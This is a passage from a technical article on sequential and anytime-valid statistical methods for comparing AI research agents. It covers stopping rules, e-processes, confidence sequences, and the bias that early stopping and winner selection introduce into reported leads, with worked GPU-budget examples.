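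Error spending is also useful for wider claims, even when every batch arrives on time. Information is one divided by the variance of the lead. For a fixed-set claim, three equal batches each provide a third of the total information. For a wider claim, the first run of each task provides 47% of the final information and the first two provide 78%, because later batches only repeat the same tasks. The first O'Brien–Fleming-like threshold is then 0.0041, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.17.

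### Stopping when a finding has become unlikely

These thresholds save almost no runs if the models are equally good, because the evaluation then nearly always continues to the end. A futility rule stops an evaluation early if it is unlikely to find a difference. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) describes designs with an upper boundary for success and a lower one for futility, each with its own spending function. The lower boundary controls the chance of missing a real difference.

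Conditional power is one way to judge futility. It is the probability of reaching a finding at the end, given the results so far and an assumed true lead. Suppose model A leads by 0.01 after 120 runs. To reach the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.060, A would need to lead by 0.16 in the last batch. The chance of that is about 6% if the true lead is 0.08, and 0.2% if it is 0.01. The last 60 runs, or 120 GPU-days, are then probably better used elsewhere.

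A simpler rule works when the evaluator only needs to know whether a new model beats an old one. The evaluator stops after either of the first two batches if the new model is not ahead. If the models are equally good, the rule reduces the average number of runs from nearly 180 to about 113. If the new model's true lead is 0.1, the rule would wrongly end the evaluation about 3% of the time.

Futility rules need to be planned because each additional opportunity to stop early increases the risk of missing a real difference. In simulations of website experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that unplanned futility stopping reduced the chance of detecting a real difference well below the intended 80%. With planned O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and one early check, the design stayed close to its targets with a maximum sample of 502 to 519, compared with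 500 without early stopping.

Stopping for futility doesn't show that the models are equal. In the example with a lead of 0.01 after 120 runs, an ordinary 95% interval would still extend from about −0.06 to 0.08.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that checks the evidence after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the results are under one hypothesis divided by how probable they are under the other. Sampling continues while the ratio stays between two limits:

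upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly choosing the first hypothesis, and β the accepted chance of wrongly choosing the second. The limits keep the actual error rates close to these values.

For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a system completes a task 50% of the time or 20%. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the limits are 16 and 0.21. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

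| Run | Result | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 2.5 | Continue |
| 2 | Failure | 1.6 | Continue |
| 3 | Success | 3.9 | Continue |
| 4 | Success | 9.8 | Continue |
| 5 | Success | 24.4 | Stop and choose 50% |

Four failures in a row would have taken the ratio to 0.15 and ended the test in favour of 20%. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about nine runs on average if the true rate is 50% and about seven if it is 20%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs 17. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is exactly 50% or exactly 20%.

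The weakness is that the test has no maximum length, so an unlucky sequence of runs could exceed the budget. With independent runs, the test ends eventually with probability 1, and in this example it would take only about ten runs on average even at the least favourable success rate. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it warns that the test may never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. The test also takes a long time if each run must finish before the next one starts. Five runs of two days each would take ten days, while an evaluator with 17 GPUs could finish the fixed test in two days.

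### Checking in parallel batches

On GPU clusters, checking results after each of a few large batches gives nearly all the benefit of continuous checking. Pocock worked out an example with a true difference of half a standard deviation, which matches a lead of 0.1 in the running case. Testing after every pair of observations required 117 observations on average, while five equally spaced tests required 115. Testing after every pair could also take up to 242 observations, well over the running case's budget of 180 runs.

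The following table compares ways of checking when the true lead is 0.1. The three batches use Pocock's thresholds.

| Design | Average runs completed | Average GPU-days | Average calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early checks, 60 GPUs | 180 | 360 | 6 days |
| Three batches of 60, 60 GPUs | 116 | 233 | 3.9 days |
| Check after every pair, 2 GPUs | 117 | 233 | 117 days |
| Check after every pair, 60 GPUs, staggered starts | 117 | 291 | 5.8 days |

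In the last design, the evaluator starts a new pair every 1.6 hours so that results arrive steadily. When the evaluation stops, 58 runs are still in progress and on average half finished, so about 58 GPU-days produce no scores. With batches, no runs are in progress when the evaluator decides whether to stop. The continuous designs are slightly more likely to detect the lead (90% compared with 88%) because they may use more than 180 runs.

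On a larger cluster, running in batches can still take more calendar time, as it does with successive halving. If the deadline matters more than saving GPU-days, it may be better to run everything at once.

The evaluator should wait for every run in a batch to end before checking the results, because runs that end early may differ from the rest. An agent that gives up quickly produces an early score, often a low one. Counting only the runs finished by then would penalise a model that sometimes gives up early and otherwise works until the time limit.

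While the evaluator grades a batch, the GPUs can either sit idle or run the next batch. If grading takes three hours, leaving 60 GPUs idle wastes 7.5 GPU-days at every check. Starting the next batch wastes the same amount only if the evaluation stops and the evaluator cancels those runs. Starting is therefore usually better, provided that nobody looks at the new runs before deciding whether to stop.

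If runs already in progress are allowed to finish after a decision to stop, their results can shrink the lead below the level that justified stopping. Suppose A leads by 0.09 after 120 runs, just enough to stop under O'Brien–Fleming. Another 20 runs, ten per model, are in progress and show no difference. The combined lead is then 0.077, or 2.3 standard errors, which is below the 2.45 that justified stopping. In 1978, Pocock described this problem as unresolved and suggested analysing the final data in the ordinary way while acknowledging that a stopping rule had been used. An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating in advance that the decision uses only completed batches and that all later runs will be cancelled.

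Pocock also recommended keeping interim results from the doctors in a trial, who might otherwise change how they treated patients. The same applies to engineers who maintain the scaffold, since they might adjust the tools of a model that is behind.

### Evidence from robot trials

Robot experiments closely resemble research-agent evaluations because each trial takes considerable time and effort. Comparisons typically use only 10 to 60 trials per setting. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a method for comparing two robot policies (the trained programs that control a robot's movements) when each trial either succeeds or fails.

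The evaluator sets an error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. Before the trials begin, STEP calculates which combinations of success counts will end the comparison at each point. It spreads the allowed error evenly, so with a 5% error rate and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the error allowed so far. STEP then uses an optimisation procedure to count as many combinations as possible as findings within that allowance. If none of these combinations has occurred by the last trial, the comparison remains undecided.

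Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and two earlier sequential methods to recorded trials. The table shows the number of trials per policy that STEP would have needed.

| Task | Success rates | Maximum | Trials before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
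| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials of each policy, compared with 554 and 578 for the earlier methods. The reported saving of up to 32% is the reduction from 578 to 392. A fixed plan would have used 1,500 trials of each policy, so most of the reduction from that number came from sequential testing in general. One of the earlier methods was faster than STEP on the aubergine task, where it needed only 125 trials.

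The maximum number of trials had little effect on easy comparisons. Raising it from 50 to 500 on the towel task delayed the decision only from 19 trials to 23. An evaluator can therefore set a high maximum without adding many trials when the difference is large. Small differences still needed many trials. Snyder and colleagues estimated that the maximum would have to be about 500 to confirm the 8-point difference on the carrot task.

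Based on these numbers, 30 pass-or-fail research tasks, run once each, could probably reveal a difference of about 35 percentage points but not one of 10. STEP uses only each policy's total number of successes, so it would gain nothing from having both models attempt the same tasks. The real robots did their trials one after another, so checking after each trial took no extra time, an advantage that GPU runs finishing in parallel don't have.

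Many research tasks give scores between 0 and 1, which STEP can't use. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential comparison to such scores with a method called N-SCORE. The method is based on an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the next section explains. The paper tested it on five real and five simulated robot tasks that gave partial credit.

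| Method | Score used | Real trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Either | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE | Success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 286 | 598 |

The totals include both policies and count every undecided comparison at its full planned length. Most of the improvement came from the more detailed scores, not from the new method. When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP was still faster. Another existing method that can use partial credit needed 260 real and 604 simulated trials.

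An evaluator whose tasks already have graded scores should therefore avoid converting those scores to pass or fail before testing. However, a model can make more progress on average without completing more tasks, so a higher average score is not evidence that it succeeds more often.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

When an evaluator is measuring one system's score rather than comparing systems, it makes sense to stop once the interval around the score is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that does this with Bayesian credible intervals. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a prior and a statistical model.

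By default, optstop uses 97% intervals. In the main experiment, it stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points on either side. It can also stop repeating individual test items once their results are clear. A backup rule ends the evaluation if more data barely narrows the interval.

When a system almost always fails, the interval around its estimated success rate can become narrow and close to zero before a rare success occurs. If the estimated score is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the actual width has to be below 0.01. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, the normal rule stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, while the stricter rule continued to 910 trials and ended with an estimate of 0.8%.

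Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran all the trials while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. None of the settings tested the extra caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

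Stopping with optstop guarantees the width of the interval, but not how often the interval contains the true value. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true population average only about 80% of the time. The intervals support a claim about the fixed set of items, while the simulations tested a claim about the wider population. With the simulations' settings, leaving out the variation between items would by itself reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%, close to the 80% observed.

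The savings are also large because the original plans included so much data. An evaluation of 2,000 trials can stop early if a few hundred already give the required precision. Evaluations of research agents rarely have that many trials to spare. Kampa and colleagues, for example, ran each system only 35 times, fewer than the 54 trials used in even the fastest of Pilditch's nine settings.

The running case has a run variance of 0.04, so 35 runs would give a 97% interval about 0.15 wide, even for a fixed-set claim. Reaching a width of 0.05 would take about 300 runs, or 600 GPU-days, so the rule would never stop the evaluation early. If a width of 0.2 were enough, the evaluator would need about 19 runs and could stop after three repeats of each task, or 21 runs. But the evaluator could have calculated this from the expected variance and planned 21 runs from the start.

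A precision rule is more useful for research runs when the variance is uncertain. In the running case, the evaluator planned 180 runs to get a margin of 0.058 for A's lead on the 30 tasks. After 120 runs, each model has two runs per task, enough for a fairly good estimate of the run variance. If that estimate is below about 0.027, the margin is already at most 0.058, and the evaluator can stop and save 120 GPU-days. If the true variance were 0.04, an estimate that low would occur only about 2% of the time. Stopping this way has little effect on the rate of false findings, because the decision depends on how noisy the runs are and not on which model is ahead.

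## Stopping at any time with a valid error rate

Planned checks keep the error rate at 5% only if evaluators stick to the plan. But they may check the results every day, add tasks as they become available, or continue because a lead is almost significant. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated poker evaluations in which the true average winnings were zero. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th gave a false finding in 61% of these evaluations.

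Anytime-valid methods keep their stated error rate however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever the evaluation stops. But they usually need stronger evidence, which matters when each task takes several GPU-days.

### Measuring evidence with bets

The simplest anytime-valid test works like a series of bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to reject the hypothesis that model A is no better than model B. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on A before each task. After the task, the evaluator multiplies the gambler's money by:

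1 + stake × (A's score − B's score)

The stake is the share of the money at risk. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. A stake between 0 and 1 therefore ensures that the money never becomes negative. When the running product reaches 20, which is 1 / 0.05, the evaluator concludes that A is better.

| Task | A's lead | Product at half stake | Product at full stake |
|---|---|---|---|
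| 1 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.92 |

The product grows faster on pass-or-fail tasks that A passes and B fails. At half stake, each such win multiplies the product by 1.5, so seven wins in a row bring it to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6. At full stake, each win doubles the product, so five in a row bring it to 32. Tasks with the same result for both models leave the product unchanged.

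A loss shrinks the product more when the stake is high. At half stake, one early loss raises the number of wins needed from eight to ten. At full stake, one loss takes the product to zero, where it stays. Full stake is therefore a poor choice for pass-or-fail tasks, but it can work well for graded tasks, where a difference of exactly −1 is rare.

The evaluator can change the stake for each task based on earlier results, but must set it before seeing the next result. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) proposes a test of this kind for models that read financial charts, so that evaluators who pay for each model call can stop early. To test for a lead in either direction, the evaluator can also keep a second product for bets on B and declare a lead only when one of the products reaches 40, which keeps the total error rate at 5%.

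### Why the error rate stays below 5%

The product is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. The 5% guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The proof has three steps:

1. If A is no better than B, the expected lead on the next task is zero or less, whatever the earlier results were. The next factor therefore averages at most 1, and the expected value of the product never rises above its starting value of 1.
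2. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the product reaches 20. All later factors are then exactly 1, so the expected value is still at most 1 after any number of tasks.
3. The product is never negative. If it reaches 20 with probability p, its expected value is at least 20 × p. Since that can't exceed 1, p is at most 1/20, or 5%.

The number of tasks and the number of checks do not appear in the proof, so neither affects the guarantee.

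For example, suppose we bet the full stake on each pass-or-fail task, the models are equally good, and exactly one of them passes each task. The product then doubles or falls to zero with equal probability, so it can reach 20 only if A wins the first five tasks. This has a 1 in 32 chance, or 3.1%, which is below 5% because the product jumps from 16 to 32 and never equals 20.

### Confidence sequences

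The evaluator can use the same bets to test other values of A's true lead. To test whether the lead is at most 0.05, for example, the evaluator subtracts 0.05 from each observed lead before multiplying by the stake. The evaluator can keep a separate product for each possible value, and can bet in the other direction to rule out values that are too high.

At any point, the values not yet rejected form an interval, and the series of these intervals is a confidence sequence. The chance of ever rejecting the true lead is at most 5%, so the probability that every interval contains it is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees this coverage only at a single point chosen in advance. The intervals in a confidence sequence never widen, because a rejected value stays rejected.

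A confidence sequence is useful when the decision depends on the size of a lead. An evaluator could keep adding tasks until the interval lies entirely above 0.05, or until it is narrow enough to rule out any important difference.

### The price in the running case

Suppose both models attempt each task three times and the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about tasks beyond those tested. Model A's average lead on a task then has a variance of 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 / 3, or about 0.047. If A's true lead is 0.10, an ordinary one-sided test after 30 tasks has about an 80% chance of detecting it.

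To estimate how long the e-process takes, it helps to add logarithms instead of multiplying factors. The test ends when the sum reaches log 20, or about 3.0. At full stake, the average logarithm of one factor is roughly:

true lead − (true lead² + variance) / 2

For a true lead of 0.10, this is 0.10 − (0.01 + 0.047) / 2, or 0.072 per task, so the product takes about 42 tasks on average to reach 20. A more exact calculation, assuming normally distributed leads, gives 0.075 per task and about 40 tasks. Both task counts ignore how far the product overshoots 20, which adds one or two tasks. The ranges below are from the more exact calculation, without and with overshoot.

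| True lead | Ordinary test, tasks for 80% power | E-process, average tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 116 | 115–120 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 40–42 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 14–15 |

The ordinary figures assume a known variance, and an ordinary test of that size misses a true lead 20% of the time. The e-process detects any of these leads if there are enough tasks.

The running case has only 30 tasks. If the true lead is 0.10, the product has a little under a 30% chance of reaching 20 within those tasks, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 55 tasks. If the 30 tasks gave an average lead of exactly 0.10 with the usual spread, the product would be about 9. The lower limit of a one-sided confidence sequence would then be about −0.03, compared with 0.035 for an ordinary one-sided interval.

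Each task uses six runs, or 12 GPU-days, so 40 tasks would take 480 GPU-days, more than the budget. Detecting a true lead of 0.25 would take about 15 tasks and leave half the budget unused.

The main obstacle is the limit on the stake. If A led by exactly 0.10 on every task, the product would be only 1.1³¹, or 19.2, after 31 tasks. The stake can't exceed 1 because the evaluator has to allow for a task on which A scores 0 and B scores 1. If the scoring rules kept A from ever trailing by more than two-thirds of a point, the evaluator could use a stake of 1.5, and the average would fall from about 40 tasks to 32. The limit on how far A can trail has to come from the rules rather than from earlier results, because A could trail by more on a later task.

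If many more tasks were available, running each one once would be better. The variance of a lead would rise to 0.10 and the test would take about 65 tasks, but only 130 runs instead of 240.

### What counts as one observation

The first step of the proof requires that, if A is no better, A's expected lead on the next observation is zero or less given all the earlier results. For a wider claim, a newly sampled task meets this condition but another repeat of an old task does not, because a model that did well on a task is likely to do well on it again.

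Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good overall. On half of all tasks, A always passes and B always fails, and on the other half it is the reverse. An evaluator runs each task three times and wrongly treats every repeat as a separate observation, at half stake. A task that favours A then multiplies the product by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so three such tasks in a row are enough to reach 20. The chance that the first three tasks all favour A is 1 in 8, well above 5%. Other sequences can also reach 20, which brings the chance of a false finding within 14 tasks to about 25%.

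The solution is to average the three repeats into one lead per task and multiply once per task, so that the 5% guarantee holds. In this example, the product would then need at least eight favourable tasks to reach the stopping threshold, and more if some went the other way.

The guarantee also fails in the running case, though less severely. If the models are equally good overall and the evaluator counts three repeats of each task separately at full stake, the expected product grows by about 6% per task, because the task-by-model variance makes the repeats correlated. After 30 tasks the expected product is about 5.7, but the guarantee requires it to be at most 1.

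Groups of related tasks cause the same difficulty. Wang recommends placing one bet on each group of dependent results, and notes that shuffling the results does not make them independent. If several research tasks share a codebase, the evaluator can average their results into one observation, although this leaves fewer observations.

The tasks also have to be run in random order. Suppose A leads by 0.25 on language tasks and trails by 0.25 on image tasks, and the benchmark has 15 of each. If the language tasks come first, the product will probably approach or pass 20 before the first image task. The evaluator would then conclude that A is better overall, although the two models are equal.

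When runs happen in parallel, the evaluator should process the results in the random order chosen at the start, not the order in which runs finish. With 60 GPUs, ten tasks can run at once. If the evaluator updates the product only after each batch of ten, the guarantee still holds, but sometimes a few more tasks will be finished than necessary.

For a fixed-set claim, the evaluator can draw a task at random from all 30 each time, including tasks already used, and give each model a fresh run. The expected lead is the average lead over those 30 tasks. With a true lead of 0.10, this would also take about 65 pairs of runs on average, or 130 runs. Three planned checks at Pocock's threshold would take slightly fewer, 116 runs, even though they test for a lead in either direction.

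### One overall result or one per group

An evaluator may want to know which model is better on each group of tasks, such as language or image tasks, as well as overall. One way to do both is to keep a separate confidence sequence for each group and combine them into an overall interval. According to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, this is much less efficient than pooling all the tasks into one sequence.

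Suppose N tasks are split into J equal groups of N / J tasks. A pooled interval has a width proportional to 1 / √N. Each group's interval has a width proportional to √(J / N), and averaging the limits of the J intervals does not reduce that width. The combined interval is therefore at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, and usually wider still because the groups must share the 5% error rate.

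Detecting the same lead then takes at least about J times as many tasks. With three groups in the running case, the average would rise from 40 tasks to at least 120. An evaluator who needs only an overall result should decide how much weight to give each group, draw tasks in those proportions and keep a single product.

The paper tested this on recorded answers from two language models to exam questions in 57 subjects. The better model led by about 10 percentage points. The median evaluation stopped after 305 pairs of answers with one pooled sequence, compared with 30,385 with a separate sequence for each subject. This hundredfold difference overstates the general benefit of pooling, because the paper deliberately used a conservative method of combining subjects, and more efficient ones exist.

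Even the pooled method used more data than the theoretical minimum. A one-sided version needed 227 pairs on average. By the paper's calculation, the minimum is 117 for any test that has the same 5% error rate and is sure to detect the lead eventually.

Separate sequences also change the best division of runs among groups. To minimise the width of the combined interval, each group's number of observations should be proportional to:

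(weight × standard deviation)^(2/3)

If one group's weight times standard deviation is eight times another's, Neyman allocation gives the first group eight times as many observations, while this rule gives it four times as many. The two rules differ because the widths of separate intervals add up, whereas independent errors in a pooled average partly cancel. For a pooled sequence that adjusts for each group's average lead, Neyman allocation is again the best choice in large samples.

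### When less noise saves few runs

Reducing the noise in each observation doesn't always make an anytime-valid test much faster. Li and colleagues studied this in poker, where luck hides most of the difference in skill. They used AIVAT, a method that removes part of the luck from each hand's score. When a card is dealt, for example, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of that card to the player and adds the average value of the cards that could have been dealt. The adjustment averages zero, so it doesn't change a player's expected score.

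They applied this to 71,439 hands played by 15 set-ups of language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. They measured how many hands a confidence sequence took to reach a margin of 1 big blind, the larger of the game's two forced bets. The original scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the adjusted ones with one type of sequence, but only 1.37 times as many with another.

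The 74-fold result comes from an asymptotic method, which estimates the variance from the data and has a guarantee only in the limit of many observations. The 1.37-fold result comes from an empirical-Bernstein method, which has an exact guarantee as long as no score exceeds a stated limit. Its margin can never be smaller than:

4 × largest possible score × log(2 / 0.05) / number of hands

A player could win or lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand, so reaching a margin of 1 takes at least about 2,950 hands, no matter how little luck remains.

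Both results may overstate the benefit. The asymptotic method's error rate, nominally 5%, averaged 7.1% across all the tests and 12.4% on the adjusted scores, so it was faster partly because it allowed more errors. For the exact method, the limit of 200 holds for the original scores, but Li and colleagues had no proof that it holds for the adjusted ones. In a smaller poker game where they could prove a limit, it was 13 chips for the original scores and 117 for the adjusted ones. A higher limit slows the exact method and could cancel much of the gain from lower variance.

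The same thing happens in the running case. Unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of each task's lead from 0.047 to 0.02. For a true lead of 0.10, an ordinary test would then need about 12 tasks instead of 29. The full-stake e-process would still need about 35, down from 40, because the limit on the stake matters more than the noise. The exact method from the poker study would do even worse. With leads between −1 and 1, its margin after 30 tasks would be at least 0.49.

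Exact methods benefit more from low variance when there are thousands of observations. In a simulation with four groups in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, exact intervals that adapt to the measured variance needed a median of 4,520 observations, compared with 7,980 for intervals based only on the range of possible scores. Evaluations of research agents rarely have that much data, and 30 tasks are also too few to rely on an asymptotic guarantee without checking it by simulation.

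AIVAT itself would be hard to use for research agents because it requires the probability of each random event. These probabilities are easy to calculate for a deck of cards but usually impossible to calculate for the many choices an agent makes during a long run.

### Making a fixed-size test anytime-valid

An evaluator who knows the maximum number of tasks can avoid most of the cost of an e-process. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test and repeatedly predict how it will end:

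1. Plan an ordinary test for the maximum number of tasks, with an error rate of 4.75% instead of 5%.
2. At any point, calculate the test's conditional power (its chance of ending in a finding), assuming that A has no true lead on the remaining tasks.
3. Stop and conclude that A is better if this probability reaches 95%.

For a one-sided test with normally distributed leads and a known standard deviation, the probability after n of N tasks is:

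Φ((total lead so far / standard deviation − 1.67 × √N) / √(N − n))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.67 is the number of standard errors that the final test requires. The guarantee follows from the same argument as for bets. If A is no better, the probability starts at 0.0475 and doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 0.95 is at most 0.0475 / 0.95, or 5%.

The table below shows the average lead each method would need to stop in the running case, assuming three repeats per task and the expected spread of leads.

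| Tasks completed | Predictive test | Full-stake e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 40 | – | 0.10 |

The predictive test is easier to pass than the e-process at every point up to 30 tasks. With a true lead of 0.10, its power is at least 80.7%, against 81.3% for the ordinary test. But the e-process can continue past 30 tasks if more become available.

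In Holmes and Walker's main example, with about 500 observations, the ordinary test had 90% power, the predictive test 91% and an e-process 44%. The predictive test needed a maximum sample about 2% larger to match the ordinary test's power, but it used 20% to 25% fewer observations on average when there was a real effect. The savings are smaller with little data. A 20-observation plan became one with a maximum of 21 and an average of 17.1, and a 50-observation plan became one with a maximum of 51 and an average of 40.9. For 30 tasks, this suggests saving about five tasks, or 60 GPU-days, if the true lead is about 0.115. Pocock's planned checks save somewhat more on average, but they need a larger maximum sample and a fixed schedule.

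The figure of 44% understates what e-processes can do, because that e-process spread its bets over a wide range of possible effects, most of them much larger than the true one. In a similarly difficult problem with 100 observations, reported in *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025), the ordinary test had 91% power. A betting test had 79% power when the true effect was known in advance and 47% when it had to be learned from the data. An evaluator with a good estimate of the effect from earlier models can therefore expect to do better than 44%, but still worse than with the predictive test.

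The predictive test requires more assumptions than the e-process, which needs only a known range of scores and properly sampled tasks. For the predictive test, the evaluator has to know or simulate how the leads would vary if A were no better. If the variance is unknown, Holmes and Walker estimate it from the results so far, find the stopping threshold by simulation and wait for a minimum amount of data before the first check. Research scores can be far from normally distributed, so an evaluator with 30 tasks should simulate from realistic scores to check that the error rate stays near 5%.

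Koning and van Meer show that even if the predicted probability never reaches 95%, an evaluator who stops early can use it as the error rate for a new test on different tasks. The overall error rate stays at 5%. When the probability is used this way, the original test can use the full 5%.

Suppose A's average lead in the running case is 0.10 after 20 tasks, and the evaluator then finds that the graders for the other ten are faulty. A has a total lead of 2.0 and needed about 1.95 over all 30 tasks, so the predicted probability is about 53%. The evaluator could replace the faulty tasks with a new set and test A's lead on it with an error rate of 53%. Such a high rate is acceptable because a model that is no better than B would rarely have built such a large lead in the first 20 tasks. The evaluator has to choose the new test before seeing any of its results.

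## Reading and reporting a reduced or stopped evaluation

A valid stopping rule limits how often an evaluation shows a lead that doesn't exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the reported size is right. A lead large enough to end an evaluation early is usually an overestimate, and so is the score of a model chosen because it scored best. Null results are also easy to misread, because a few failed runs rule out much less than they seem to.

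### Why early stopping exaggerates a lead

Suppose model A truly leads model B by 0.10 on the 30 tasks in the running case. The evaluator checks after each of three batches of 60 runs, using Pocock's threshold. The evaluation stops after the first batch if the measured lead is at least 0.118, so every lead that ends it there is too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of these leads is:

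true lead + standard error × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here z is the number of standard errors from the true lead to the threshold, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The standard error is 0.052 and z is 0.35, so the average is 0.153, about 50% larger than the true lead.

| Design | Chance of stopping after 60 runs | Average lead when it stops there | Average lead over all evaluations |
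|---|---|---|---|
| One test after 180 runs | – | – | 0.100 |
| Pocock | 36% | 0.153 | 0.114 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 6% | 0.202 | 0.108 |

The average lead across all evaluations is much closer to the true lead, because those that continue past the first check have mostly had bad luck so far. A stricter early threshold makes early stopping rarer, but the measured lead is then more exaggerated in the evaluations that do stop early.

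### Evidence from clinical trials

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed that a treatment reduced risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the other trials showed no significant benefit.

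The gaps were largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the size of the gap.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Berry, Carlin and Connor, 2010) argued that the comparison sorts trials by their results, since a trial stops early only if its measured effect is large. In the same exchange, Goodman, Berry and Wittes wrote that bias is a property of a whole procedure and can't apply to only the trials that stopped. The study team replied that the stopped trials still showed larger effects when compared with all the trials combined, with a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71.

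The running case suggests that both sides are partly right. The procedure overstates the lead by only 0.014 overall, but a reader of an evaluation that stopped at the first check should expect an overstatement of about 0.05. The ratio of 0.71 probably exaggerates the effect of early stopping, for the reason the critics gave.

A simulation avoids this problem because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and selected those that met a strict threshold halfway through. The median trial in this group overstated the reduction in risk by 14.9 percentage points, and the true reduction was about two-thirds of the measured one. Among trials that ran to completion and had significant results, the overstatement was 5.3 points. Paying attention only to significant findings therefore causes some exaggeration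 even without early stopping.

### Correcting a lead after early stopping

One way to adjust the estimate is to find the true lead at which all evaluations run under the design, whenever they stop, would report the observed lead on average. For a lead of 0.153 at the first Pocock check, this gives about 0.143. Averaging only over evaluations that stop at that same check gives 0.100. The second method corrects the error that matters to someone reading a stopped evaluation, but it is unstable near the stopping threshold. A measured lead of 0.13 would give an estimate of about −0.09, which is hard to believe when A's lead was large enough to stop the evaluation.

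Fresh runs are more dependable. Stopping after 60 runs saves 240 GPU-days, and the evaluator could use half of them for a second batch of 60 runs, whose size does not depend on the results. The second batch alone gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.052. Averaging the two batches would give a more precise estimate, but it would keep half of the exaggeration and come to about 0.127 on average.

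A confidence sequence still contains the true lead at its stated rate after early stopping, but the measured lead can be too high. The report should therefore give the whole interval.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of several models has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. Suppose six models are equally good and each has 30 runs with a run variance of 0.04. The standard error of each model's average is √(0.04 / 30), or 0.037. The highest of six independent normal values is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model's score is on average about 0.046 too high. The lowest score is too low by the same amount, so the gap between first and last place averages about 0.09.

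The inflation grows with the number of candidates. It would be 0.021 with two models and 0.068 with 20 versions of a scaffold. It is small when one model is clearly better than the others, because chance then rarely changes which model scores highest.

For a wider claim, the choice of tasks adds to the inflation, since the benchmark may happen to include tasks that suit the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 public leaderboards were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. The two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

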